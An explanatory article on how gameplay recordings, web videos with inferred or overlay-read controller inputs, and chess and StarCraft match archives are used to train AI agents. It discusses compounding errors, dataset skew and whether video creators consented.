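# Games and virtual worlds as sources of human behaviour data for AI agents

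## How agents learn from recorded play

A person playing a video game leaves an unusually complete record of what they did. The computer draws every image the player sees and receives every key the player presses, so a program can store the two together with exact times. AI developers train agents on these records. An agent is an AI system that chooses actions step by step in an environment, such as a game or a room with a robot in it. Its policy is the learned rule that turns what it observes into an action. A demonstration is a recording of a person doing a task that includes both the observations and the actions. The larger collections of game demonstrations now run to thousands of hours.

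### What a game records

*GameHorizon Suite* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes one of these collections, for which a laboratory at Tencent, the Chinese games company, recruited 100 experienced players and recorded 5,000 hours of play across 21 commercial games. The video runs at 60 frames a second and is accompanied by 411 million timestamped keyboard and mouse events, about 23 for every second of play. Some games also save the state of the match, such as each player's position and remaining health, which video shows only in part. Players who talk over a headset add speech. Games that depend on decisions, such as what to build or which ally to abandon, produce a list of choices that a researcher can read without watching any video.

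Action labels, which record the key, button or stick movement that went with each frame, are scarce. Text seldom contains anything like them, and neither does ordinary video. A film of someone driving shows the road bending, but not when or how far the driver turned the wheel. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot learning, makes the same point about videos of people doing chores, which cover a huge range of activity but contain no commands that a robot could execute.

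Developers can get real commands by recording people as they operate robots. This occupies a robot and an operator, someone has to put the objects back after each attempt, and a mistake may break something. A robot arm can practise unattended if the task resets itself, such as dropping an object back into the bin it came from, but washing a cup does not reset itself. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AceAction-5M*, cite these difficulties as a reason for turning to games, where the frames and inputs are recorded together and a failed attempt damages nothing.

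### Behaviour cloning

The simplest way to turn demonstrations into an agent is behaviour cloning, which trains a policy to predict the action a person took in the same situation. A recent example is ZETA, an agent for the open-world crime game Grand Theft Auto V. Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) built it starting from about 4,000 hours of people playing with gamepads.

The researchers first took one frame from the recordings every 200 milliseconds and paired it with the player's stick and button inputs from 200 to 400 milliseconds later. The gap gives the model time to compute an action in live play. At five frames a second, 4,000 hours yield about 72 million pairs. In training, the policy (a neural network) receives a frame with a few seconds of history and assigns a probability to each possible action. The training program checks the probability assigned to the action the player took, then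 adjusts the network slightly to raise it. It repeats this across the whole dataset.

The quantity that training pushes down is the loss. For one moment it is

L = −log π(a | o)

where o is the observation, a is the human's action, and π(a | o) is the probability that the policy gave to that action. Suppose a driving agent has only three actions, and that in one frame the human steered left:

| | Early in training | Later |
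|---|---|---|
| Steer left (the human's action) | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Go straight | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Steer right | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Loss (natural logarithm) | 1.61 | 0.36 |

Only the first row enters the loss. The other two matter because the probabilities have to add up to one.

Now suppose the dataset holds ten near-identical frames with an obstacle ahead, and that the players went left in seven of them and right in three. The lowest average loss the policy can reach is 0.61, and it gets there by giving left a probability of 0.7 and right 0.3. If left was the better route, the clone will still go right three times in ten. It copies the mixture of players, weaker ones included, and the loss contains no term for winning or for driving well. (A cruder method that predicted one average steering angle would do worse still and aim near the middle of the obstacle.)

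Players also hold keys down for long stretches, so the previous action usually predicts the next one very well. Yue, Green and colleagues (2025), in *Pixels to Play*, found that their agent could score well on recordings by copying the last key press, but then played badly. Hiding past actions from the network fixed most of this problem, though the agent did somewhat worse in games where timing depends on what the player has already done. Lu and colleagues instead added a second stage of training in which they halved the weight of each successive repeat, so that two seconds of unchanged controls count about as much as two separate actions.

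### When the agent leaves the recorded path

A cloned policy learns from situations that people got into. Once it acts for itself, its actions determine what it observes next, so a small error can lead it into a situation that no recorded player encountered.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows how mistakes can compound when an agent imitates recorded play. Suppose the agent errs with probability ε at each step, as long as it stays in situations like the recorded ones. If mistakes didn't affect later steps, the expected number over T steps would be Tε. But one mistake can put the agent in an unfamiliar situation, where it may go wrong at every remaining step. The first mistake can happen at any of T steps and can affect up to T steps, so the expected number of mistakes can reach T²ε. For one minute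 of play at five decisions a second, with an error rate of one in a thousand, the expected number is 0.3 if mistakes don't affect later steps and up to 90 if they do.

In the racing game Super Tux Kart, a controller trained to copy a human driver kept falling off a track that floats in space. More laps of human driving didn't help, because the laps were nearly all alike and the controller learned little from them about recovering from its own mistakes. In Super Mario Bros., a controller trained to copy a planning program, rather than a person, often left Mario stuck against an obstacle, because the planner had always jumped well before reaching one.

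Their remedy, called DAgger, lets the learner drive, asks the expert for the right action in each situation the learner reaches, adds the answers to the dataset and trains again. After 15 rounds the kart no longer fell. DAgger requires an expert who is available during training. Researchers working from an archive of old matches can't ask the players what they would have done in situations that never came up.

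ZETA had a similar problem. Its policy sometimes stalled, outputting one empty action after another, with the sticks centred and no button pressed. Lu and colleagues made recovery examples by placing five repeated frames with empty actions before a real player's continuation, so that the policy learned to come out of a stall. The finished system completed 20 hours of the game's main story. Cloning alone doesn't account for this result, because a second model kept notes and reviewed the objective while the cloned policy worked the controls.

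How fast errors must accumulate depends on the assumptions. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that under the logarithmic loss given above, the shortfall need only grow in proportion to the length of the task. The proof assumes that the expert always does the same thing in the same situation and that the network can represent the expert's rule. Human players are less consistent, and for experts who vary their actions at random, Foster and colleagues find that quadratic growth can be unavoidable unless a wrong move is easy to correct. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that with continuous controls, errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a stable environment. Demonstrations that cover a wide range of situations avoid this, so the variety of a dataset matters as well as the number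 of hours it contains.

Accumulating errors may not be the only reason these agents fail. Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, wrote scripts that imitate human movement to generate unlimited demonstrations for simulated robot tasks. Policies that chose one action at a time almost completely failed, while policies that committed to 25 actions at once did well. But a policy that chose a new action at every step from a slightly out-of-date observation also did well, even though it had as many chances to make errors as the policies that failed. One possible explanation is that human movement follows a plan that the current frame doesn't reveal. In other runs, performance held steady or improved while the loss on held-out recordings got worse. A low loss on recordings is therefore weak evidence of good play, so developers have to test the agent by letting it play.

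### Other models trained on the same records

An inverse dynamics model infers which action a player took from the frames before and after it. It estimates p(aₜ | o₁, …, oₙ), the probability of the action at time t given the whole clip. This is easier than the policy's task because later frames show the action's effect, such as the character in the air after a jump. Developers train the model on a small labelled set and use it to label video that has no record of inputs. When Yue and colleagues added public video with inferred labels to a tenth of their labelled data, the policy's perplexity on held-out play fell from 1.40 to 1.08. (Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so 1 would be perfect prediction.) A policy trained with all the true labels still did better. Wang and colleagues chose to record real inputs because inferred ones can differ from what the player pressed. But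 inferring actions from video makes far more training material available. *NitroGen* (2026) reports cloning from 40,000 hours of footage across more than 1,000 games.

A world model predicts the next observation from the current observation and an action, written p(oₜ₊₁ | oₜ, aₜ). Recorded play suits this too, because it contains situations, actions and their results. A policy can then practise inside the predicted world without playing the real game. Gao and colleagues cite Dreamer 4, which learned long Minecraft tasks this way from existing recordings. They also warn that the quality of such practice depends on the model and its training data. For example, a world model trained on laps in which nobody left the track has little basis for predicting what happens when a player does.

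A reward model predicts how people would score behaviour. Its training data is human feedback, often in the form of comparisons, since many people find it easier to say which of two clips is better than to give each a mark. The model assigns each clip a score r, and the scores imply a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The probability that a rater prefers one clip to another is modelled as a logistic function of the difference between their scores, known as the Bradley–Terry model. Equal scores give 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.73 and a lead of three gives 0.95. Training uses the same kind of loss as cloning, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's actual choice. Reinforcement learning can then make an agent more likely to take actions that lead to high scores. Google DeepMind collected such comparisons to calibrate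 reward models for SIMA 2, an agent trained first on human play (*SIMA 2*, 2025). A reward model that matches people's judgements on existing clips can still give wrong scores when an agent, in search of a higher score, reaches behaviour that no rater ever saw.

### How to act and what to aim at

Recorded play can teach an agent both how to act and which goals to pursue. Zhang and colleagues describe an agent told to approach a building, fight the enemy there and then fall back to cover. The agent may fight very well but pursue the wrong goal, chasing an opponent when it should have retreated.

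A key press is direct evidence of skill, but the goal behind it usually goes unrecorded. About half of ZETA's 4,000 hours were free play with no set task, so only the players knew what they were trying to do. In the other half, players had tasks to carry out, and the game's writers set the goals of its missions. One mission involves escaping the police by boat. A developer might want to use the steering in another product without the escape. Behaviour cloning does not separate the two by itself, because it trains the agent to match the player's actions regardless of their purpose.

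Comparisons between clips give more direct evidence of people's aims, though much depends on what the rater was asked to judge. A rater who picks the clip in which a tree is cut down faster is assessing skill at a task that someone else chose. The scores don't show whether anyone should want the tree cut down.

Zhang and colleagues took about 2,150 hours of play from full-time in-house staff who had consented and held a Gold rank, and about 2,100 more from Counter-Strike match recordings that they collected online. These recordings raise the same three questions as any other dataset of recorded play: what the players agreed to, who they are and how closely they resemble the people the agent will later deal with, and what their behaviour in a game shows about the values an agent should act on outside one.

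## Public gameplay videos in OpenAI's VPT and NVIDIA's NitroGen

People have uploaded enormous amounts of gameplay to video sites, but the footage almost never shows which keys or buttons they pressed, so a developer who wants to train an agent to imitate the players must first recover their actions. OpenAI pointed out in 2022 that language models don't have this problem, because the next word in a text serves as the label. OpenAI trained a model to infer the missing actions from the video. Researchers at NVIDIA later collected videos in which players displayed their controller on screen, and built software to read it.

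### Volunteers in MineRL

OpenAI worked with Minecraft, a game in which players dig up blocks and turn them into tools and buildings. The game sets no fixed goal, but players need some items to get others. They need wood to make a wooden pickaxe and a wooden pickaxe to mine stone, and the chain continues through iron to diamond.

Guss, Houghton and colleagues (2019) had already collected Minecraft demonstrations for *MineRL* without using web video. They opened a public game server, which players found on ordinary server lists. Before playing, each person consented on a web page to anonymous recording, under university rules for research on people. They then installed a plugin that sent the researchers every message between their copy of the game and the server. These messages describe the state of the game, so the researchers could reconstruct a session and re-render it with different lighting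 or from another camera position.

Players chose among tasks such as chopping wood or finding a diamond, and earned in-game currency in proportion to their score. In the open-ended survival mode, they earned it only for time spent, because Guss and colleagues didn't want to impose a goal on people who were choosing their own. The first release contained more than 500 hours of play from 1,002 player sessions.

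In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) used behaviour cloning to train Minecraft agents on different amounts of play. The agents began to make crafting tables, which most later tools require, only when trained on more than 5,000 hours. The largest dataset held 70,000 hours, and OpenAI estimated that hiring people to record that much would have cost millions of dollars.

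### How VPT labelled web video

OpenAI therefore hired players for a much smaller job. The players installed a modified copy of Minecraft that saved the screen image and their keyboard and mouse input 20 times a second. The researchers first asked them just to play normally, then later requested particular activities, such as chopping trees or building a simple house in ten minutes.

The researchers trained an inverse dynamics model on about 1,960 hours of these recordings. The model processes 128 frames at a time, or 6.4 seconds of play, and estimates the player's input at every frame. Frames near the end of each 128-frame window have few later frames to base an estimate on, so the researchers advanced the window 64 frames at a time and kept only the estimates for the middle 64.

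The model correctly identified 90.6% of key presses in recordings held back from training. Its estimates of mouse movement had an R² of 0.97, meaning they accounted for 97% of the variation in the real movements. These figures come from the hired players' recordings, because web videos have no true labels to check against. Labels on web videos may be somewhat worse.

Baker and colleagues estimated that inferring actions took about a hundredth as much data as predicting them, based on a comparison with a policy cloned from the same recordings. The policy has to predict what a person intends to do next, whereas the inverse dynamics model mostly has to learn how the game responds to each input. In a smaller experiment, they labelled the same videos with inverse dynamics models trained on different amounts of play, then trained a policy on each set of labels. The policies improved quickly as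 the inverse dynamics models' training data rose to 100 hours, and hardly at all beyond that.

To find videos, the researchers searched the web for phrases such as "minecraft survival for beginners". They rejected videos whose titles or descriptions mentioned things such as games consoles, multiplayer or animation, which left about 270,000 hours. Much of this still showed the wrong game mode, or had a channel logo or the player's face over the picture. Five workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, labelled 8,800 still images as usable or unusable. A classifier trained on their labels then checked three frames of every second of video, which reduced the collection to about 70,000 hours.

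The search terms affected what the agent could learn. Most were for guides, tutorials or the first episode of a series, so the dataset probably contains many videos of people explaining the early game to an audience. Nearly all the terms were in English.

### Cloning the players

OpenAI's researchers ran the inverse dynamics model over the 70,000 hours of video and trained a policy to predict the inferred actions. The policy received only the current and earlier frames, as it would in live play.

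Players press keys in combination, which complicates the prediction. Suppose in some situation half the players move forward and attack, while the other half move left and drop an item. A policy that predicts each of the four keys separately will give every one a probability of 0.5. If it then chooses each key independently, it produces each of the human combinations with a probability of only 1 in 16. Seven times in eight it does something that no player did, such as pressing all four keys or none. Baker and colleagues avoided most of these mismatches by having the policy make a single choice among 8,461 possible combinations of inputs. If the chosen combination included moving the mouse, the policy then picked one of 121 movements.

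Frames in which players did nothing caused another problem. The hired players pressed no key and left the mouse still in 35% of frames, but early versions of the agent often did so in more than 95%. One likely reason is that the picture hardly changes once an agent stops, so it keeps receiving frames like those in which people also stood still. OpenAI responded by deleting training frames that had no input. ZETA, the Grand Theft Auto agent, stalled in a similar way.

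The finished policy had half a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, and took nine days to train on 720 graphics processors. It could chop down trees, cut the logs into planks and turn the planks into a crafting table, which takes a proficient person about 50 seconds and 970 consecutive actions. It also swam, hunted animals and climbed by jumping and placing a block under its feet. But it did these things much less often than people who were trying to make progress, making 0.19 crafting tables per hour of play compared with 5.44 for the hired players.

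Baker and colleagues improved the policy by training it further on more selective data. After training on about 3,000 hours of video from the opening minutes of new games, it made 2.5 times as many crafting tables but showed no new skills. When it was trained instead on 420 hours of hired players building houses, it made 213 times as many and began to make wooden and stone tools. The house recordings all featured the same short task and had real action labels, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from each. The web video still mattered, because only the policy first trained on all 70,000 hours made stone tools after further training on the house recordings.

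### The diamond pickaxe

OpenAI then set the agent the harder task of making a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes of entering a new world. Even with 20 minutes, hired players failed more than half the time.

Reinforcement learning can only reward an agent for things it sometimes does. Collecting one log takes 60 attack actions in a row. An agent that attacked at random half the time would succeed about once in 2⁶⁰ attempts, or roughly a billion billion. When Baker and colleagues started reinforcement learning from an untrained network, the agent never learned to collect logs reliably.

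OpenAI gave the agent points for each item on the way to the pickaxe, from an eighth of a point for a log to eight points for the pickaxe itself. The agent learned to mine iron ore and build a furnace when it started from the policy cloned from web video, but it never learned to smelt the ore. It learned the whole sequence when it started from the version with extra training on early-game video, over roughly 1.3 million ten-minute games, or about 25 years of play.

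| Item | VPT agent's success rate | Human players' success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Iron pickaxe | over 80% | 57% |
| Diamond | almost 20% | 15% |
| Diamond pickaxe | 2.5% | 12% |

VPT's agent was the first to make a diamond pickaxe in Minecraft. It matched or beat people on the earlier steps, but people made the pickaxe about five times as often.

This training needed a safeguard against forgetting. While an agent is learning to collect logs it earns nothing for knowing how to use a furnace, so the later skill can disappear before it becomes useful. Baker and colleagues added a penalty for moving away from the cloned policy:

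penalty = ρ × Σ π₀(a) log [π₀(a) / π(a)]

Here π₀(a) is the probability the cloned policy gives to an action a, π(a) is the probability the new policy gives it, and ρ sets the strength of the penalty. The sum, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, runs over all possible actions. It is large if the new policy almost rules out something the cloned policy did often. The researchers reduced ρ during training so the agent could depart from human habits once it had found something better. Without the penalty, the agent never obtained anything beyond logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables.

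The videos thus taught the agent plausible actions, while its aim came from a list of rewards that OpenAI wrote. Baker and colleagues also tried to obtain aims from the players themselves, who often say what they are about to do. About 17,000 hours of the footage had captions. The researchers trained a version of the policy that received the captions along with the picture, then gave it their own sentences. The agent collected more seeds when told that it was going to collect seeds, and similar sentences worked for wood, dirt and exploration. But instructions to hunt or gather flowers had no clear effect, and an agent with materials for a stone pickaxe often made one when told to make a weaker wooden one, following what players usually did in that situation instead of the instruction.

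### How NitroGen reads the controller

OpenAI's inverse dynamics model had learned only how Minecraft responds to a keyboard and mouse. If every other game also needed 100 hours of labelled play, covering a thousand games would take 100,000 hours of recording. *NitroGen*, released in January 2026 by researchers at NVIDIA and four American universities, avoided this recording by using labels that players had already put on the screen.

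Some players run software that draws an input overlay, usually a small gamepad in a corner of the picture with the pressed buttons lit up. The practice began mainly among speedrunners, who compete to finish games as fast as possible, and spread to other players of action games. NitroGen gathered 71,000 hours of such footage through keyword searches and deliberate selection across games, genres and skill levels. The 38,739 videos came from 818 creators and averaged an hour and 50 minutes.

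NitroGen's software first has to find the gamepad, which can appear anywhere on the screen and in many designs. It samples 25 frames from each video and compares them with about 300 pictures of common controllers, matching distinctive points such as the corners of buttons. If at least 20 points line up with one of the pictures, it crops the frame to the gamepad.

A neural network then takes the cropped gamepad from each pair of consecutive frames and predicts which buttons are pressed and where each stick sits on an 11-by-11 grid. Labelling real overlays by hand would have been slow, so the researchers generated 8 million training frames by drawing gamepads onto game footage. They randomised the button and stick positions and varied the gamepads' size, transparency and compression. The correct labels were known for every frame because the drawing program had set the positions.

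The last stage removes idle footage. In a trial on the full 71,000 hours, the policy predicted "no input" too often, as OpenAI's early agents had. So the researchers kept a stretch of video only if the player was pressing a button or moving a stick in at least half of its time steps. This left 55% of the footage, or about 40,000 hours. They also covered the gamepad overlay in the remaining video, since the policy might otherwise learn to predict inputs from the overlay instead of the game.

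The filter is most likely to remove moments when players take their hands off the controls, which they often do to read, study a puzzle or decide where to go. The remaining footage shows people acting, but much less of the waiting that a sensible plan may require.

To test the labels, the researchers recorded six games themselves and saved the true inputs. The software read buttons with an average accuracy of 0.96 per frame and stick positions with an average R² of 0.84. *NitroGen* reports stick scores from 0.92 for the Xbox One controller to 0.77 for the PlayStation 5 controller, so the policy learns from less accurate stick labels when a video shows a PlayStation 5 controller. The test recordings imitated the variety of real overlays, but creators' own videos have other problems. Overlay software adds a small delay, and many players change their stick sensitivity or reassign buttons, so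 the same press can mean different things in two videos of the same game.

OpenAI's inverse dynamics model can label videos that don't show the player's controls, but only if it has learned how the game responds to them. NVIDIA's overlay reader works on any game played with a gamepad, but only on videos from the minority of players who display a controller overlay.

### What NitroGen could do

NitroGen's policy has 500 million parameters. The researchers adapted it from GR00T N1, an NVIDIA model for controlling robots, after removing the part that processes language. The policy takes a single frame as input and outputs the next 16 actions together. Adding earlier frames brought no benefit, perhaps because the current frame in an action game usually shows what the player needs to do.

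The policy learns by a method called flow matching. The training program takes the player's real sequence of actions, a, and some random noise, ε, and mixes them:

xₜ = (1 − t)ε + ta

At t = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at t = 1 it is the player's actions. The network receives the frame, the mixture and the value of t, and learns to predict a − ε, the direction from the noise to the real actions. During play, it starts with fresh noise and takes 16 steps, each in the direction it predicts. Different noise can lead to different actions, so where players acted differently, the policy can follow one choice instead of averaging them.

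The researchers tested the policy on 30 tasks, three in each of ten commercial games. Eleven involved combat, ten involved reaching a place or crossing terrain, and nine depended on a feature specific to the game. Attempts usually lasted a few minutes, though some tasks might take a person hours of practice. The researchers ran the policy five times on each task without extra training on that game, and human judges decided whether each attempt succeeded.

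Average completion ranged from about 38% to 62%, depending on the type of task and whether the game was in two or three dimensions. The policy made only five attempts at each task, so small differences between these groups mean little. It did about as well in games that generate a new layout each time as in games with fixed levels that it might have seen in training, so memorised routes probably don't explain its success. But the researchers paused each game while the policy computed its next actions, so the scores don't show whether it could keep up in real time.

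They also measured how much this training helped with an unfamiliar game. They left one game out of the 40,000 hours, trained the policy on the rest and then gave it a limited amount of play from the missing game. For comparison, they trained an identical network on the missing game alone. One of the two games they tried was a 3D action role-playing game, which combines real-time fighting with a character who grows stronger. With 30 hours of play from that game, the results in *NitroGen* were:

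| Type of task | Trained on other games first | Trained on this game only | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combat | 73.3% | 48.3% | 52% |
| Navigation | 60.0% | 48.0% | 25% |
| Specific to the game | 66.6% | 63.3% | 5% |

Combat and navigation work similarly in many action games, so practice in one game helps in others. A feature found in only one game has to be learned in that game, and the gain of about three percentage points on tasks that involve such features could be due to chance.

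The other game was a roguelike, shown at an angle from above, in which levels change from one attempt to the next. Training on 40,000 hours of web video of other games gave an average relative gain of only 10%. When combined with 60 hours of play from the roguelike, this training raised completion from 48.1% to 53.0%. Using 120 hours of roguelike play and no other games raised it to 57.8%, so recording another 60 hours of the roguelike would have helped more than adding the web video. The web video is more valuable where new recordings are scarce and the game resembles those already in the dataset.

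NitroGen has no memory of earlier frames and takes no instructions in words. The researchers describe it as a fast-reacting system that cannot plan far ahead, and they expect others to add planning and language through further training.

### The 818 creators

The 71,000 hours from 818 creators average about 87 hours per creator, or roughly 47 videos, which is more than two working weeks of play. If a few creators supplied several hundred hours each, most of the others supplied far less than the average. MineRL's 500 hours came from 1,002 sessions of about half an hour each, though one volunteer could play several sessions. NitroGen's final dataset is about 80 times as large but may come from no more people.

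The small number of creators matters because behaviour cloning reproduces the mixture of players in the data. If only one or two people recorded a game, the policy cannot separate what the game requires from one person's habits, including their custom button settings. Many games are in or near this position. In *NitroGen*, 685 of the roughly 1,080 games have less than ten hours of video each, which is little more than five videos of average length. At the other end, 15 popular games have more than 1,000 hours each and together make up over a third of the dataset.

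The hours are also spread unevenly across genres. Action role-playing games account for 34.9%, platformers (games of running and jumping between ledges) for 18.4% and action-adventure games for 9.2%. According to the NitroGen paper, the method favours action games and games played with a gamepad, and the agent may do worse in strategy and simulation games, which depend more on planning and a keyboard.

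This skew has several causes. People play strategy games mostly with a mouse and keyboard, which the overlay reader can't read. Players are most likely to display their controls where quick, exact inputs impress or teach viewers. The filter for idle footage also removes more from slow games than from fast ones. Adding more videos of the same kind would not correct the skew. The creators also differ from players in general because they chose to publish their play, which most players never do.

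### What the creators agreed to

The volunteers in MineRL consented before recording began. OpenAI's hired players answered an advertisement stating that their play would train AI models, and the researchers used pseudonyms to protect the players' identities when the recordings became public.

In OpenAI's *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022), Baker and colleagues call the web videos publicly available and list the search terms used to find them, but they do not name the platforms or say whether any creator gave permission. The paper's code repository offers the trained models and the hired players' recordings, which were also used in a later Minecraft competition called BASALT. It does not list the web videos, so creators can't use it to find out whether OpenAI trained on their work.

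The NVIDIA team also describes its footage as publicly available, both in the paper and on the *NitroGen* project page, but doesn't mention asking the 818 creators for permission in either place. The Decoder reported in *Nvidia wants to create universal AI agents for all worlds with NitroGen* that the videos came from YouTube and Twitch. The researchers released the dataset and the trained model, so other developers can now train agents on these creators' play.

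Whether a company may copy a public video and train an agent on it depends on copyright law and the platform's terms, and a creator may object even where both permit it. The question is more pressing for videos with input overlays. Their creators deliberately showed their inputs, but they did so for viewers who wanted to see how a difficult sequence was done, often years before anyone trained a general game-playing agent on such footage. Their effort also supplied the action labels that OpenAI had to pay people to record.

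Baker and colleagues noted that a player could spell out personal information, such as a name, or an offensive message in Minecraft blocks, and that an agent might learn to reproduce it. They expected this to be too rare to matter. Their filter removed footage that showed the player's face. NitroGen's training frames can contain the live chat beside a stream, including viewers' messages. The policy receives each frame at 256 by 256 pixels, too coarse for most chat text to be legible, but the original videos show the messages at full size.

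## Match archives from chess, StarCraft and Counter-Strike

OpenAI and NVIDIA had to work out from video which buttons people pressed. Some games save the players' actions themselves. A chess site stores the list of moves, and anyone with that list can set up every position in the game. StarCraft, a strategy game in which players build bases and armies and fight over a map, saves a replay, which according to *STARDATA* (2017) contains every command the players gave. The game can show the match again by starting from the same opening and carrying out the commands in order, so nobody has to guess a label. (Online games of Diplomacy leave similar logs, which also include the players' messages.)

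Match files take up very little space. Lichess, a free chess site, had published 7.95 billion rated games by June 2026, and its compressed files average about 316 bytes a game. The files also record the result and both players' ratings, which gameplay videos seldom show, so a developer can choose whose play to imitate.

The rules of chess stay the same, so old move lists remain usable. StarCraft's makers kept changing the game, and *STARDATA* warns that a replay recorded in one version can fail or produce corrupted data when played in another.

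### Maia and the moves of ordinary chess players

A Lichess rating rises when a player wins and falls when they lose. In 2020 the average was 1525, with 5% of players below 1000 and 10% above 2000. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) used these ratings to train Maia, a set of chess policies that predict the moves people at a given level will play.

Maia's developers sorted chess games into nine rating bands, from 1100–1199 to 1900–1999, and kept only games in which both players belonged to the same band. They trained a separate neural network on 12 million games from each band. The network design came from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, but Maia's networks learned to predict the move a person made. Each network receives the position and the last six moves by each side, and gives a probability to every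 possible move.

Strong chess programs search through possible replies several moves ahead before choosing a move, but Maia doesn't. Adding a small amount of search lowered the accuracy of its predictions by 5 to 10 percentage points.

They tested the networks on 10,000 other games from each band, skipping the first five moves by each side, which players often know by heart, and any move made with less than 30 seconds on the clock. Move-matching accuracy is the share of the remaining positions in which the model's top prediction was the move the person played. A position usually offers 20 or more legal moves, so random guessing would rarely succeed. The table shows where each model did best, along with the strongest tested versions of two ordinary chess programs, Leela and Stockfish.

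| Model | Rating band it predicted best | Accuracy in that band |
|---|---|---|
| Maia 1100 | 1200 | 50.8% |
| Maia 1300 | 1400 | 51.8% |
| Maia 1500 | 1700 | 52.2% |
| Maia 1700 | 1800 | 52.7% |
| Maia 1900 | 1900 | 52.9% |
| Leela | 1900 | 46.0% |
| Stockfish | 1900 | 41.1% |

Each Maia network predicted moves most accurately for players rated close to those it had learned from. When the network trained on 1900-rated players predicted the moves of 1100-rated players, its accuracy fell to 46%.

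Chess sites had long offered weaker opponents by limiting how far ahead Stockfish could look. Such an opponent loses about as often as a beginner, but McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that it doesn't play like one. Every version of Stockfish they tested, however limited, matched strong players' moves better than weak players' moves. Maia predicted people's serious mistakes better than Leela did, as well as their good moves. (It can say less about mistakes made in a panic, because the researchers left out moves made when time was short.)

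Maia plays like an amateur because its training rewards it for matching amateurs' moves. It learned from 12 million human games per rating band, and more games of the same kind wouldn't have made it much stronger. The same number of games against itself is enough to take Leela from random moves to superhuman play.

### Later chess models

*Maia-2* (2024) replaced the nine networks with one that takes the players' ratings as an input, and trained it on 169 million games. Maia-3, which Monroe, Eilender and colleagues introduced in *Chessformer* (2026), does this by mixing two lists of numbers that the network learns in training, one for the weakest possible player and one for the strongest. For a player with rating k, the network receives

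eₖ = γ · e_weak + (1 − γ) · e_strong, where γ = (5000 − k) / 5000

A rating of 1500 gives γ = 0.7, so the input is 70% weak and 30% strong. A developer can get a beginner's move or a master's from the same network by changing k.

Monroe and colleagues compared the models on the same 884,049 positions from Lichess games:

| Model | Year | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Maia, using the closest band | 2020 | 51.6% |
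| Maia-2 | 2024 | 52.0% |
| Allie | 2024 | 55.9% |
| Maia-3 | 2026 | 57.1% |

*Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) describes Allie, which also predicts how long a person will think and when they will resign. Maia-3 is less than a quarter of Allie's size and uses no search. It does noticeably better when it receives the previous seven positions as well as the current one, even though the rules require only the current position and a few details such as castling rights. People's earlier moves seem to reveal something about their plans.

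Move-matching accuracy has reached 57% after six years of work, and nobody should expect it to come near 100%. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) points out that the same player won't always make the same move in the same position. If 60% of players at some level choose one move and 40% choose another, no model can score above 60%. A model that always picks the first move scores as well as one that correctly estimates the proportions, even though it never plays the move that 40% of players choose. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) criticises move-matching accuracy for missing this variety.

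Researchers have also moved from modelling groups of players to modelling individuals. Early attempts retrained Maia on one person's games and, according to *Matilda* (2026), needed at least 5,000 of them to gain 4 or 5 percentage points in accuracy. The newer Maia4All first learns the styles of a set of prototype players, each with about 2,500 games. It then identifies which of them a new player resembles, and can start predicting that person's moves from about 20 games.

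### When the clone is stronger than the players

An agent that learns a population's habits through behaviour cloning doesn't always play at that population's level. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) reports that the Maia chess model trained on 1100-rated players had a Lichess blitz rating of 1487, nearly 400 points higher than theirs.

The likely reason is that Maia always plays the move to which it assigns the highest probability. Suppose that in some position six players in ten find the right move and the other four each make a different mistake. An individual player goes wrong 40% of the time, while Maia always plays the right move. Maia therefore repeats the mistakes that most players at that level make, but loses many of the one-off slips. This may also be why most of the Maia networks were best at predicting players rated slightly above those they were trained on.

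A developer who wants to restore the human players' mistakes can have the agent sample its actions from the predicted probabilities. A cloned agent's strength therefore depends on how it picks its actions as well as on whose play it learned from.

### AlphaStar and StarCraft II

Human play in StarCraft II is harder to clone. A match lasts about ten minutes and involves thousands of actions, and players can't see the opponent's army unless their own units are nearby. At each step they choose a command, the units that will carry it out and a target, which gives around 10²⁶ possibilities.

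Blizzard, the maker of StarCraft II, released packs of anonymised replays from the game's ladder, which matches online players of similar rating. It announced the first pack in *The StarCraft II API Has Arrived*. DeepMind used the replays to train AlphaStar, which in 2019 became the first AI to reach Grandmaster, the game's top league.

Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, trained a policy to predict players' actions in 971,000 replays from players rated above 3,500, the top 22%. They then trained it further on 16,000 games won by players rated above 6,200. This agent, trained only by imitation, reached an average ladder rating of 3,699, better than 84% of players.

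That was a strong result for cloning alone, but it put the agent near the bottom of the range of players it had copied. It was also about 2,500 points below the winners whose games it had studied last. Vinyals and colleagues estimated a player's chance of winning as

P(win) ≈ Φ((r − r′) / 568)

where r and r′ are the two players' ratings and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. By this formula, the agent would beat a player rated 6,200 less than once in 100,000 games.

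Maia played better than the people whose games it learned from, while the AlphaStar agent trained by imitation mostly played worse than the players it copied. Compounding errors probably explain much of the difference. One clumsy fight can leave the StarCraft agent with an army and an economy that good players seldom have, so the training games show few examples of how to continue. Errors probably compound less in chess because games are shorter and each turn offers far fewer choices.

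DeepMind closed the gap with self-play, in which agents learn from matches against each other. Each match ended with a reward of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss. An agent that trains only against its latest self can forget how to beat one strategy while learning to beat another. DeepMind therefore kept earlier copies as opponents in a league, and the main agents met the hardest ones most often. If an agent beat an opponent with probability x, the chance of choosing that opponent was proportional to (1 − x)ᵖ, with p a positive number, so opponents it always beat were never chosen. Other agents, called exploiters, trained to find weaknesses in the main agents, which then had to learn to defend against them.

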